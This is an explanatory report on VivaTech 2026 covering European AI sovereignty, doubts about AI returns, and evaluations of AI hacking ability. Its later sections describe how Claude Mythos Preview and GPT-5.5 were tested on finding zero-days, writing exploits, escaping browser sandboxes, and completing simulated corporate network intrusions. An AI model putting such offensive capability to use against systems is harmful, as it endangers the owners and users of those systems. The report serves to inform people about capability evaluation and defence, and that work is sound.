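# AI security, sovereignty and returns at VivaTech 2026

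## The VivaTech show and the three questions Fortune heard there

VivaTech is a technology trade show held at the Porte de Versailles exhibition centre in Paris for four days every June. Its organisers call it Europe's biggest startup and tech event. Startup founders go to meet investors and customers, large companies go to show products and find suppliers, and heads of government go to give speeches and tour the stands. The organisers dropped the name Viva Technology for the tenth edition in 2026, as Davies (2026) reported in *From Jeff Bezos to Europe's AI push*.

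VivaTech grew out of plans for the 90th anniversary of Publicis, the French advertising group that Maurice Lévy ran for thirty years. Lévy did not want a coffee-table book or a black-tie evening, and someone at a planning meeting suggested finding 90 startups. Publicis ran a competition that drew 6,500 applications, and Lévy decided to invite all the applicants, he told Ahmed (2026) in *I had to turn down President Obama*. He then brought in the French financial newspaper Les Echos and Bernard Arnault, chief executive of its owner, the luxury group LVMH. By Lévy's account, they had neither a plan nor a budget, and close to 45,000 people came to the first edition in 2016. Lévy had organized a gathering of technology executives before, when French president Nicolas Sarkozy asked him to hold one alongside the 2011 G8 summit. Within six weeks, he had assembled a group that included Mark Zuckerberg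 and Jeff Bezos.

Publicis and the Les Echos group still ran the show together in 2025, when VivaTech (2025) listed Google, LVMH, Orange, BNP Paribas and La Poste as founding partners. The organisers counted 180,000 visitors that year, four times as many as in 2016, along with 14,000 startups and more than 3,600 investors and funds. VivaTech (2026) reported in April that the number of startups had tripled since 2016 and the number of investors had grown twelvefold.

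The tenth edition ran from 17 to 20 June 2026 in a bigger hall on three floors. Fabrion (2026), in *VivaTech*, a wrap-up for the French startup publication Maddyness, gives the exhibition space as 70,000 square metres, 20,000 more than the year before. VivaTech (2026) announced more than 200,000 visitors, over 15,000 startups, 1,155 speakers and more than 4,500 exhibitors, 61% of them international, in its closing release. Visitors were of 165 nationalities, slightly fewer than the 171 in 2025. Germany was the guest country and sent some 200 startups. India, the partner country for AI, sent more than 80, and its prime minister, Narendra Modi, attended. All of these figures are the organisers' own counts, and organisers have an incentive to report high numbers.

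### Fortune's report

Beatrice Nolan, a technology reporter at the American business magazine Fortune, spent the week at the show and published *Europe's AI wake-up call* (Nolan, 2026) in the magazine's AI newsletter on 25 June. She reports that three subjects dominated: the hacking abilities of new AI models, Europe's control over its own access to AI after a US order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, and whether AI is worth what companies spend on it. She interviewed four executives. Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president at Amazon, talked about security and sovereignty. Thibault Sottiaux, who heads core platforms at OpenAI, talked about security and about customers who want to know what they get for their money. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, discussed sovereignty, and Philippe Rambach, chief AI officer of the French electrical-equipment maker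 Schneider Electric, described how he trains staff and picks projects. Nolan also quotes remarks the AI researcher Yann LeCun made to the broadcaster CNBC about the danger of a bubble.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos were frontier models in June 2026. Companies increasingly use such models as agents, which carry out tasks of many steps by using software tools. For example, an agent might search a company's files, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, who spoke at the show, had become known for an agent called OpenClaw.

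A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code that uses the flaw to break into a system or disable it. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. It protects only those who install it, so an attacker with an exploit can still get into any machine whose owner has put off the update. The people Nolan met were worried because AI models can now find unknown vulnerabilities and write exploits for them quickly and in large numbers, and criminals or hostile states might get hold of such models before most organisations have strengthened their defences.

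AI sovereignty is the ability of a state or company to keep using and governing AI whatever a foreign government or supplier decides. How much of this ability it has depends on its control of the AI stack, the layers on which AI runs: energy, chips, data centres, cloud services (computing power rented over the internet), models and applications. A state or company can control one layer and rent the others. A French hospital could run a French application on a French model in a data centre outside Paris and still depend on American chips. Gomez and DeSantis disagreed over how many layers a country needs to control.

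Return on investment, or ROI, is the gain from a project, less its cost, divided by its cost:

ROI = (gain − cost) / cost

A company that spends €100,000 on an AI tool and gains €130,000 from it has a return of 30%. If it gains only €80,000, the return is −20%. The cost is usually easy to find on an invoice, but the gain is harder to measure because somebody has to decide what an hour of saved work is worth and whether the company did anything useful with it.

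Nolan wrongly gives the attendance as 180,000, which was the organisers' total for 2025. The same number had also been a forecast for 2026. Ahmed wrote in May that at least 180,000 people would come, and on opening day the Reuters reporters Mukherjee and Marchandon, in *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France*, expected "over 180,000". VivaTech had announced its figure of more than 200,000 four days before the newsletter appeared. The error doesn't affect Nolan's argument.

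### Whether the three subjects dominated

The word "dominated" in Fortune's headline deserves more scrutiny than the attendance. Nolan names four interviewees at a show with 1,155 speakers. All four are executives, and three work for companies that sell AI or the computing power behind it. Amazon's cloud business was both a partner of the show and an exhibitor. AWS (2026) advertised its "biggest presence ever" there and listed DeSantis first among its speakers. Nolan does remark that the world's largest cloud provider would naturally recommend large shared data centres. But none of her interviewees works for a government, a security firm or a European developer of AI models, and only Rambach speaks as a buyer.

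Other reporters' headlines were most often about Jeff Bezos. The Amazon founder spent about 50 minutes on the main stage on the first day with Dave Limp, who runs his rocket company, Blue Origin. Much of the session was about space. Bezos wants to move polluting industry off the planet, starting with the Moon, and Euronews devoted a separate story, *Jeff Bezos at VivaTech* (2026), to that argument.

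Bezos's forecast about AI spread more widely than anything else from the show. He said many smart people fear that AI will make humans redundant, but he totally disagreed: "AI is going to create a labor shortage." Gioino (2026), in *'AI is going to create a labor shortage'*, reports Bezos's argument that people have "endless" things they want to do but face barriers. He expects AI to lower those barriers, so that people attempt more and demand for human effort rises. Bezos also pointed to past industrial revolutions, which he said always created more jobs.

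The argument works only if the extra projects still need people. If AI can do both the old work and the new, more ambition need not lead to more hiring, and the precedent of steam or electricity does not settle whether it will. Gioino notes that technology companies had cut more than 115,000 jobs by the end of May 2026, close to the total for all of 2025, and that Goldman Sachs estimated AI was eliminating roughly 16,000 American jobs a month. These short-run figures do not support a long-run forecast of more hiring, but they cannot refute it either, and layoff figures reveal little about hiring elsewhere. BNN Bloomberg's *AI will lead to labour shortages, Bezos says in optimistic talk* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May in which half of Americans feared AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, though this is evidence about public mood rather than jobs. Bezos also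 has a financial interest in the outcome, since Prometheus, the startup he co-founded in November 2025 to build AI for engineering and manufacturing, has raised $12 billion.

Fabrion writes that robots "stole the show", above all the dancing humanoids of the Chinese companies Unitree and Agibot. The French startup HABS steered a Unitree machine with a volunteer's brain signals. For Nolan, the most memorable moment came when two humanoids drifted backwards during a dance and knocked two television screens to the floor. The Next Web's *VivaTech turns 10 and bets everything on AI that actually works* (2026) led with Bezos and the Moon, went on to Modi and the robots, and finished with startups that have passed a billion-dollar valuation. It gave sovereignty little more than a sentence. The reports disagree on what French president Emmanuel Macron did. The Next Web reports that he was on stage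 with Modi on 18 June, while Fabrion says that he toured the halls and did not speak on stage.

The strongest dissent came from the French trade outlet FW.MEDIA, whose *A VIVATECH, quatre visions du futur se sont affrontées* (2026) argued that AI was not the real subject of the show. It said visitors were tired of "AI washing", which means adding the letters "AI" to an existing product, and that the projects that held their attention involved robots, energy, chips, quantum computing, health and space. However, when Wilks (2026) asked people on the show floor which technology worried them most and which excited them most, the usual answer to both was AI, as he reported for Euronews in *AI dominates conversations at VivaTech*. Perhaps both reports are right, and visitors were no longer impressed by the AI label but were still thinking about the technology.

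Of Nolan's three subjects, hacking has the least support in other reporters' coverage. Tech.eu lists "Cybersecurity & Defense" as one of the five official themes, and Davies included cybersecurity on her list of things to watch, but Wilks and the wrap-ups by Fabrion and The Next Web do not discuss it. This may be partly because other reporters covered the same models as a sovereignty story. Mythos alarmed security teams because of its hacking abilities, but it was also one of the two models that Anthropic had just withdrawn. Nolan also spoke with Amazon and OpenAI executives who work on security, which probably made the subject more prominent in Nolan's reporting. Cybersecurity was a serious subject at VivaTech, but the claim that it dominated the event is based on one reporter's impression.

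Other sources give more support to the question of returns. The organisers had chosen the slogan "Artificial intelligence: impact, not illusion", which only makes sense if they expected visitors to have doubts. In his interview with Ahmed a month earlier, Lévy had picked AI adoption as one of the year's two main themes and complained that many companies that claim to be moving into AI "have not done a lot". Digital Watch's *AI, sovereignty and infrastructure dominate the opening day of VivaTech 2026* (2026) lists the execution of AI projects as one of two subjects that dominated the first day. It also reports the consultancy McKinsey's finding that 80% of large businesses invest in AI while 6% see a measurable effect on profits. The slogan is marketing, and McKinsey has a reason to publish such a gap because it sells help with AI projects. But the doubts came from several sources, including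 FW.MEDIA's weary visitors.

Almost every outlet reported on sovereignty. On opening day, the French news agency AFP published *Sovereignty fears to dog AI enthusiasm at France's Vivatech* (2026), and Mukherjee and Marchandon predicted that the subject would dominate the week. The Next Web's *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* called it the "one obsession" of the show and of the G7 summit at Evian, and Euronews ran a story on French and German calls for European AI sovereignty. Reports from later in the week count for more, because opening-day articles are mostly forecasts and journalists who expect a theme tend to find it. On the Thursday, AFP's *Europe risks 'total irrelevance' without sovereign tech* described the fair as "overshadowed" by these concerns. Fabrion, writing after the fair closed, heard the theme throughout the four days and traced much of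 it to the order against Anthropic. The Innovator even found advertisements in the toilets that showed Uncle Sam, asked readers whether they felt observed, and promoted a European alternative to Google Drive and Microsoft 365.

The order made sovereignty urgent, but it had been on VivaTech's agenda a year earlier. Before the 2025 edition, VivaTech's managing director, François Bitouzet, said in an AFP report carried by Space Daily that sovereignty had become "an absolutely strategic priority", after mattering much less only a year or two before. At that show, the French AI company Mistral and Nvidia, the American company that is the world's leading supplier of AI chips, announced a computing service called Mistral Compute. The organisers described it as sovereign infrastructure for Europe.

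## How far Europe depended on American AI before the show

At VivaTech in June 2025, European politicians were content to call American hardware sovereign. Nvidia held a conference, GTC Paris, alongside the show, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was touring European capitals to win governments' support for AI data centres within their own borders. He compared AI to electricity and the internet and called for "bold leadership" from Europe. On 11 June, Nvidia (2025) announced that European cloud and telecoms companies would install its Blackwell chips, with more than 3,000 exaflops of computing power, for "sovereign AI". An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. Nvidia did not give the precision of those calculations, and chips calculate much faster at lower precision, so the total is hard to compare with figures for other supercomputers.

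Mistral would start with 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems in France. Another 14,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, would go to the UK, and 10,000 to a German cloud for manufacturers. Macron expressed support in the announcement, and Italy's industry minister, Adolfo Urso, said his country's deal would strengthen its "technological sovereignty".

Mistral announced its own computing service the same day. Mistral AI's *Mistral Compute* (2025) presented the service, which ranged from bare servers to a fully managed platform, as an alternative to American and Chinese clouds. Customers could build an AI system to their own specification and "own it top to bottom". But Mistral said the service, a "premier NVIDIA partner", would use Nvidia's designs and tens of thousands of its GPUs. Mistral also said it would keep selling its models through the leading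 global clouds.

A year later, some observers saw these offers differently. Jennifer Schenker, in The Innovator's *Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts*, points out that Huang's data centres would run on Nvidia chips and on CUDA, the Nvidia software that programmers use to control them. The essential parts would therefore come from a US company bound by US law. Schenker writes that the EU's planned AI gigafactories would be "sovereign in name only" if their networking equipment came mainly from American or Asian vendors. After the 2026 show, The Innovator's *Key Takeaways From VivaTech 2026* reported that people increasingly saw agreements like Huang's as "sovereignty washing", though it named no critic who had said so.

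Schenker overstates the case when she also places Nvidia's cloud partners under American control, because Orange, Telefónica and Mistral are European. If Washington stopped Nvidia's exports, a European company could keep running the chips it already had, although it would have trouble replacing them and might lose software updates. A customer who rents an American model or cloud server can lose access the same day. The charge of sovereignty in name only is therefore stronger against a "sovereign" cloud that an American company runs than against Mistral Compute.

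Schaefer (2026) writes in *How the EU became a digital colony* that policymakers had long treated dependence on American technology as an abstract concern. By January 2026, as Donald Trump pushed to acquire Greenland, they had begun to see it as a strategic liability.

### Europe's position in each layer

The most detailed public account of this dependence is *Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts* (Moës, Lorente and colleagues, 2026), published in April by The Future Society, an AI policy organisation. It divides the frontier AI stack into five layers and 26 components, from raw materials to finance, and examines what each means for five aims: competitiveness, resilience, security, European values and foreign relations. These aims can conflict. If the EU built a gigafactory with an American cloud company, Europe would gain computing power but become more dependent. The paper counts 92 initiatives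 in four European Commission communications and argues that nobody has fitted them into a coherent plan.

**Chipmaking equipment** is Europe's strongest layer. The Dutch company ASML earns about 78% of the world's revenue from lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon, and it alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips require. One machine can cost more than $380 million. According to The Innovator, ASM International, also Dutch, has roughly 55% of the market for machines that deposit material one layer of atoms at a time, and Austria's EV Group has 56% of wafer bonding. But the EU has no presence in ion implanters or in several kinds of test equipment, where Japanese and American companies share the market. ASML gives Europe something to bargain with, but not a supply of advanced chips.

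Europe's dependence is most complete in **chips**. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) estimates that the EU makes around 10% of the world's semiconductors of all kinds, but its position in AI chips is weaker. Moës and colleagues describe the EU's presence in advanced processor design as "negligible" and find no considerable European share in GPUs. Europe also has no large maker of the fast memory that AI chips need, which comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

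Europe trailed the US in **computing power**, and by far more in AI supercomputers than in data centres generally. Moës and colleagues put American AI supercomputing capacity at about sixteen times the EU's. The shares of world supercomputer performance that Schenker takes from their report give nearly the same ratio, with 74.4% for the US and 4.8% for the EU. China has 14.1%. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), a staff paper published on 3 June with a proposed law on cloud and AI, gives the US 42% of the world's installed data centre capacity in 2025 and the EU 20%. That capacity includes ordinary data centres, which also do work such as storing photographs and running payrolls, and most of them could not train a frontier model.

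These data-centre figures are also based on location, not control. American companies rent much of the new space in Europe, and the European Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for 65% of European demand for data centres by 2028. Building more is slow and expensive. Getting a grid connection for a new site in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris or Dublin takes seven to ten years. Industrial electricity costs about €0.19 per kilowatt-hour in the EU, compared with €0.09 in the US, and electricity makes up 40–50% of a data centre's operating costs.

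The EU's main answer was a plan for up to five gigafactories, each with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Schenker thinks they will almost certainly run on American designs. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* argues that Europe could even end up subsidising American AI companies, because only they are large enough to fill so much new capacity. If public bodies reserved the machines for European developers, the risk would instead be that capacity went unused.

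**Cloud services** are the layer with the best data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held around 70% of the European market, according to the Commission's staff paper, while the largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had 2% each. The Innovator gives the three American companies about 65%. European providers' combined share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there since. Their revenue grew during those years, but the market grew faster, and the American companies took most of the new business.

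The Commission's staff found that European providers matched American ones on quality but offered a narrower range of services. Amazon offers around 200 cloud services, while the French providers OVHcloud and Scaleway offer around 80 each, so a customer who leaves Amazon may have to combine several suppliers and connect their systems. Moving data out can also incur fees, and staff need to learn new tools. Few customers use close to 200 services, which weakens the argument for staying, but the gap in investment is harder to overcome. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres in the third quarter of 2025 alone, while OVHcloud's capital spending for its whole 2025 financial year was €361 million.

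**Frontier models** came almost exclusively from the United States and China. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief* counts 33 models trained by June 2025 with computing power on the scale of GPT-4, the OpenAI model of March 2023. Mistral made the only two European ones. A count of large training runs is a poor measure of the models' quality, but Schenker reports that Mistral also trailed its American rivals on nearly every relevant measure, including capabilities and active users. Having fewer users can slow improvement, because developers learn from how people use a model. Moës and colleagues call this a "flywheel", which is difficult for a latecomer to start.

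### Mistral in spring 2026

In June 2026, Mistral was three years old and the only European developer that observers regularly tracked alongside OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. It was also becoming a computing company. According to Mistral AI's *AI Cloud*, the company approved the project in April 2025, received its first Nvidia racks in July and took on its first outside customers in March 2026. Outside customers had therefore been using the service, which Mistral announced at VivaTech 2025, for only about three months by VivaTech 2026.

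*Europe's Declaration of 'AI Sovereignty'* (2026), a post on a personal website, reports that Mistral was investing $830 million in computing infrastructure, which it links to 13,800 Nvidia GPUs. A much larger funding round followed in September.

An Nvidia post written for the 2026 show reports that Mistral's first 18,000 systems were running and that the company was building a 44-megawatt data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. Mistral AI's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) announces a further 10-megawatt site at Les Ulis for inference (running trained models), due to open in the third quarter, and names Airbus, BMW and ASML as industrial partners. Mistral expected to have 50 megawatts of its own computing power that summer and was aiming for 200 by 2027. Fifty megawatts is about 0.4% of the 12.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that the Commission's staff paper gives for the EU in 2025.

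Mistral still bought its most important component from the United States. Its AI Cloud page lists three Nvidia GPU models, along with Nvidia's Grace processors and x86 processors, a market that Intel and AMD dominate. Nvidia was also a partner, with the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the investment company MGX, in a planned 1.4-gigawatt campus. At a Fortune conference on 8 June, Mistral's technology chief, Timothée Lacroix, said of the chips, "Today, there is no equivalent in Europe" (Gerut, 2026, *'Getting control where we can'*). He thought it too early for Mistral to design its own chip and described the aim as "getting control where we can".

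That was a reasonable description of what Mistral could offer. Mistral publishes the trained parameters of its open-weight models, so a customer could run one on its own premises, where nobody in Washington or Paris could switch it off. The customer would still need American chips, and the model would probably be weaker than the best American ones.

### Where the data is and whose law applies

American cloud companies often answer European worries by promising to keep data in Europe, but the data's location alone does not determine which government can order the provider to hand it over. The standard example of a law that allows such orders is the US CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act).

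American prosecutors investigating a crime can obtain a French company's email from an American provider, even if the messages have never left France. They must show probable cause to get a warrant from a US court, and the provider must then disclose the messages. The European Commission notes that American authorities can obtain such access without involving any EU court or public authority. A Microsoft representative told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach US authorities without French authorisation.

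The sovereignty debate often leaves out the CLOUD Act's limits. The Act concerns criminal proceedings and does not let officials search a provider's servers at will. A separate law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, covers intelligence gathering on foreigners abroad and requires no warrant for each target. The CLOUD Act covers any provider, American or not, with enough of a presence in the United States to fall under the jurisdiction of its courts, so a European cloud company that expands there may become subject to it.

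A change in a company's ownership can change which law applies to the data it holds, even if the data doesn't move. The Dutch company Solvinity runs part of the system that 16.5 million people in the Netherlands use to prove their identity to the tax office and other public bodies. When the American company Kyndryl planned to buy Solvinity, the servers could have stayed where they were, but their operator would have had an American owner.

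Losing access to a service is a separate danger from losing the secrecy of data, and it does not involve the CLOUD Act. The Commission cites the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who lost a service after the United States sanctioned him. Encryption and local storage would not have helped. For a company that rents an AI model, loss of access may matter more than loss of secrecy, and it happened in June 2026.

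### What executives told VivaTech's pollsters

VivaTech's 2026 Confidence Barometer provides evidence of how business leaders saw these risks. The polling company OpinionWay surveyed 1,524 executives from France, Germany, Spain, Italy, the Netherlands, the UK and the United States in November and December 2025. France had 301 respondents and the other countries had 200 to 208 each, so 27% of the sample was American or British. OpinionWay used quotas and weighting to balance the sample by company size, sector and location. All the respondents worked for private companies with more than 50 employees or for startups and other young firms, and their companies sold technology or had an interest in it. The results are therefore a poor guide to small traditional businesses and the public sector.

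VivaTech (2026) reports that for 86% of the executives, a technology's origin influences how far they trust it. 92% would favour a future supplier of their own nationality, and 47% would make this a decisive factor. The preference was strongest in the United States and the UK, where 57% called it essential, while most executives in the EU countries considered it a bonus. Americans can insist on a domestic supplier more easily because the market leaders are American. The European answers also seem inconsistent with European providers' 15% share of the cloud market. A survey question about a future partner doesn't include a price or a list of missing features, so the answers show what executives would like more than what they will buy.

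Over the next 12 months, 87% planned to invest more in AI, including 53% who planned to invest significantly more. VivaTech (2026) later reported that the share planning an increase had fallen from 88% to 82% in France and by two points each in the United States and Spain. More companies buying AI would increase Europe's dependence on American AI unless European suppliers won a larger share of the business.

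The finding that 39% had shared company data with an AI tool they doubted needs more care, because its wording varies between accounts. According to the press release, these executives had shared "information about their company" with a tool they "did not fully trust". In the same release, Bitouzet, the show's managing director, calls this "confidential data". In French Tech Journal's *VivaTech Barometer* (2026), a sponsored article, Bitouzet writes of tools "whose reliability they could not verify". An executive who pasted a public sales brochure into a chatbot they did not fully trust would fit the first description without having shared confidential data. The survey shows that many executives used AI tools despite their doubts, but not that 39% had put secrets at risk or that the tools they distrusted were American.

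## AI models that find software flaws and the head start for defenders, April to June 2026

On 7 April 2026, ten weeks before VivaTech opened, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to offer the model to the public. Its researchers had found that Mythos Preview could discover unknown flaws in widely used software and write exploits for them, mostly without human help. Anthropic gave the model first to companies that make or protect such software, so that they could repair the flaws before criminals had a model as capable. OpenAI did much the same with its own models. This approach makes sense only if the models are about as capable as their makers claimed and the companies repair the flaws in time.

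### Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview

According to Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, the model's hacking skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Anthropic did not train it specifically for hacking. The same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting software flaws.

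The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report if it found one. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. The researchers concentrated on zero-days, which are flaws that the software's own developers do not yet know of, because the model could not have memorised undescribed flaws from its training data, as it might have with older ones.

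The comparison with Opus 4.6, the last model Anthropic had released to the public, did use older flaws. Opus 4.6 had found them in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript code in web pages, and Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had already fixed them. Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got partway to an exploit another 29 times. The difference is very large, but Carlini and colleagues do not give the exact number of attempts needed to calculate a success rate.

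None of the 181 exploits would have taken over an ordinary user's computer. The researchers ran them against a test program that imitates part of Firefox but lacks its sandbox, the barrier that keeps code from a web page away from the rest of the machine. Anthropic had written that Firefox's other defences would have been effective against the earlier Opus 4.6 exploits. An attacker would need at least one more flaw to get past the sandbox. In a separate case, Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities in a web browser and escaped two layers of sandboxing, so the Firefox test is still relevant even though it is easier than a real attack.

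A broader test gave each model one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 open-source projects. The researchers graded the worst crash the model could cause in each run from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of the program, though not of a company's network. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached grade 1 in 150 to 175 cases and grade 2 in about 100, but grade 3 only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at grades 1 and 2, a handful at grades 3 and 4, and ten at grade 5. All ten of those targets had their latest patches installed. Although ten in about 7,000 is a low rate, an attacker who can run a model that many times doesn't need a high one.

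The cost was also low. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. About a thousand runs, costing less than $20,000 in total, produced this and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, though Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. They also report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

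Anthropic hired professional security contractors to check Mythos Preview's reports by hand. In 89% of 198 reports, the contractors gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model, and in 98% the two ratings were at most one level apart. The 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers a larger review of 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, nearly all of them examined by outside security firms. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% deserved a high or critical rating. The two reviews measured different things, but the second suggests that Mythos Preview overrates the severity of flaws more often than the first review, reported in April, implied.

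Outsiders could check little of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws still had no patch, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes of its documents instead. If Anthropic later releases a document, anyone can check that it matches the hash. Carlini and colleagues admit that a hash proves nothing about what the document contains. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the lack of detail a big problem and wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" that he did not understand.

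### The UK institute's simulated attacks

The British government's AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos Preview. Its tests included capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the expert-level challenges and that no model could solve any of them before April 2025.

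Each challenge tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real attacker has to complete dozens of steps on several machines. To test whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack alone, the institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control of it, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test does not measure whether it could break in from outside.

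In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. At the end of the month, the institute published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*. Both scores were higher in new results the institute published in May. The institute also had a second, harder simulation, Cooling Tower, of an attack on industrial control systems.

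| Simulated attack and model | First result | May result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview's scores rose because the AI Security Institute had received and tested a newer checkpoint, a snapshot of the same model from later in its development, as *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. The institute gives no reason for GPT-5.5's extra success, but one more success in ten attempts could easily be luck. Even the gap between six and three successes is weak evidence when each model had only ten attempts. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, which no other model had done, and this strengthens the case that it was ahead.

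Neither simulated network had anyone watching for intruders or the usual defensive software, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. However, the test may have understated the model's ability. The institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the units of text by which AI companies meter and bill use, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. An attacker with more money could have let it continue.

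The institute also tracks the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend. The institute did not know whether this was a one-off jump or a faster trend, partly because its suite contained only six tasks of eight hours or more and the new models solved nearly all of them. Results from METR, a research non-profit that makes similar estimates for general software work, imply a doubling time of about four months.

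### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Some security professionals thought the alarm about Mythos Preview was excessive. *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (Insurance Journal, 2026) quotes a researcher with early access who said AI had been finding "more bugs than we know what to do with for months if not years". Schneier went further and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

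In June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that much of the disagreement came from failing to distinguish discovering a flaw from writing an exploit for it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index that mainly measures exploit writing. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The uncertainty is wide, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5.

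The evidence on discovery is more mixed. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may reflect a better model, but Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, had already used several AI scanners when they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it found problems at a more advanced level than the earlier tools.

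Curl is only one project, and its code is unusually clean, so it cannot show that Mythos Preview added nothing elsewhere. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Epoch AI seems right that the model was clearly much better at writing exploits, and that its improvement at finding flaws lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter. This was good news for companies without access to Mythos Preview, because the public models could already find many of their flaws. It also means that Anthropic was mainly denying attackers a cheap way to write exploits.

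### Who got the models, and on what terms

A staggered release gives a model first to vetted defenders and only later, or with more restrictions, to everyone else. The aim is a head start, a period in which defenders have better AI models than attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI both took this approach, but Anthropic chose a list of organisations, while OpenAI took applications and vetted them.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the launch partners of the company's programme of the same name, all of them American: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google; the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use Mythos Preview to examine their own systems and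 open-source code, and were to share what they learned as far as they could. Once the free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. They worked in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 and reported that Anthropic did not name the new members. A week later Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, which went offline within days under a US order.

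On 7 May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of the company's Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

| Access level | What the user gets | Intended user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard safeguards | Anyone |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Fewer refusals for defensive work, such as reviewing code or analysing malware | Vetted defenders |
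| GPT-5.5-Cyber | The fewest refusals, with stricter vetting and monitoring | A small group that carries out authorised break-in tests |

The levels differed mainly in which tasks the model would perform. OpenAI said the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to be more permissive than ordinary GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. From 1 June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to protect their accounts against phishing, and organisations could confirm that their login systems provided this protection. OpenAI says the programme's terms allow members to work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. At the middle level, safeguards still block requests to steal passwords, deploy malware or break into other people's systems.

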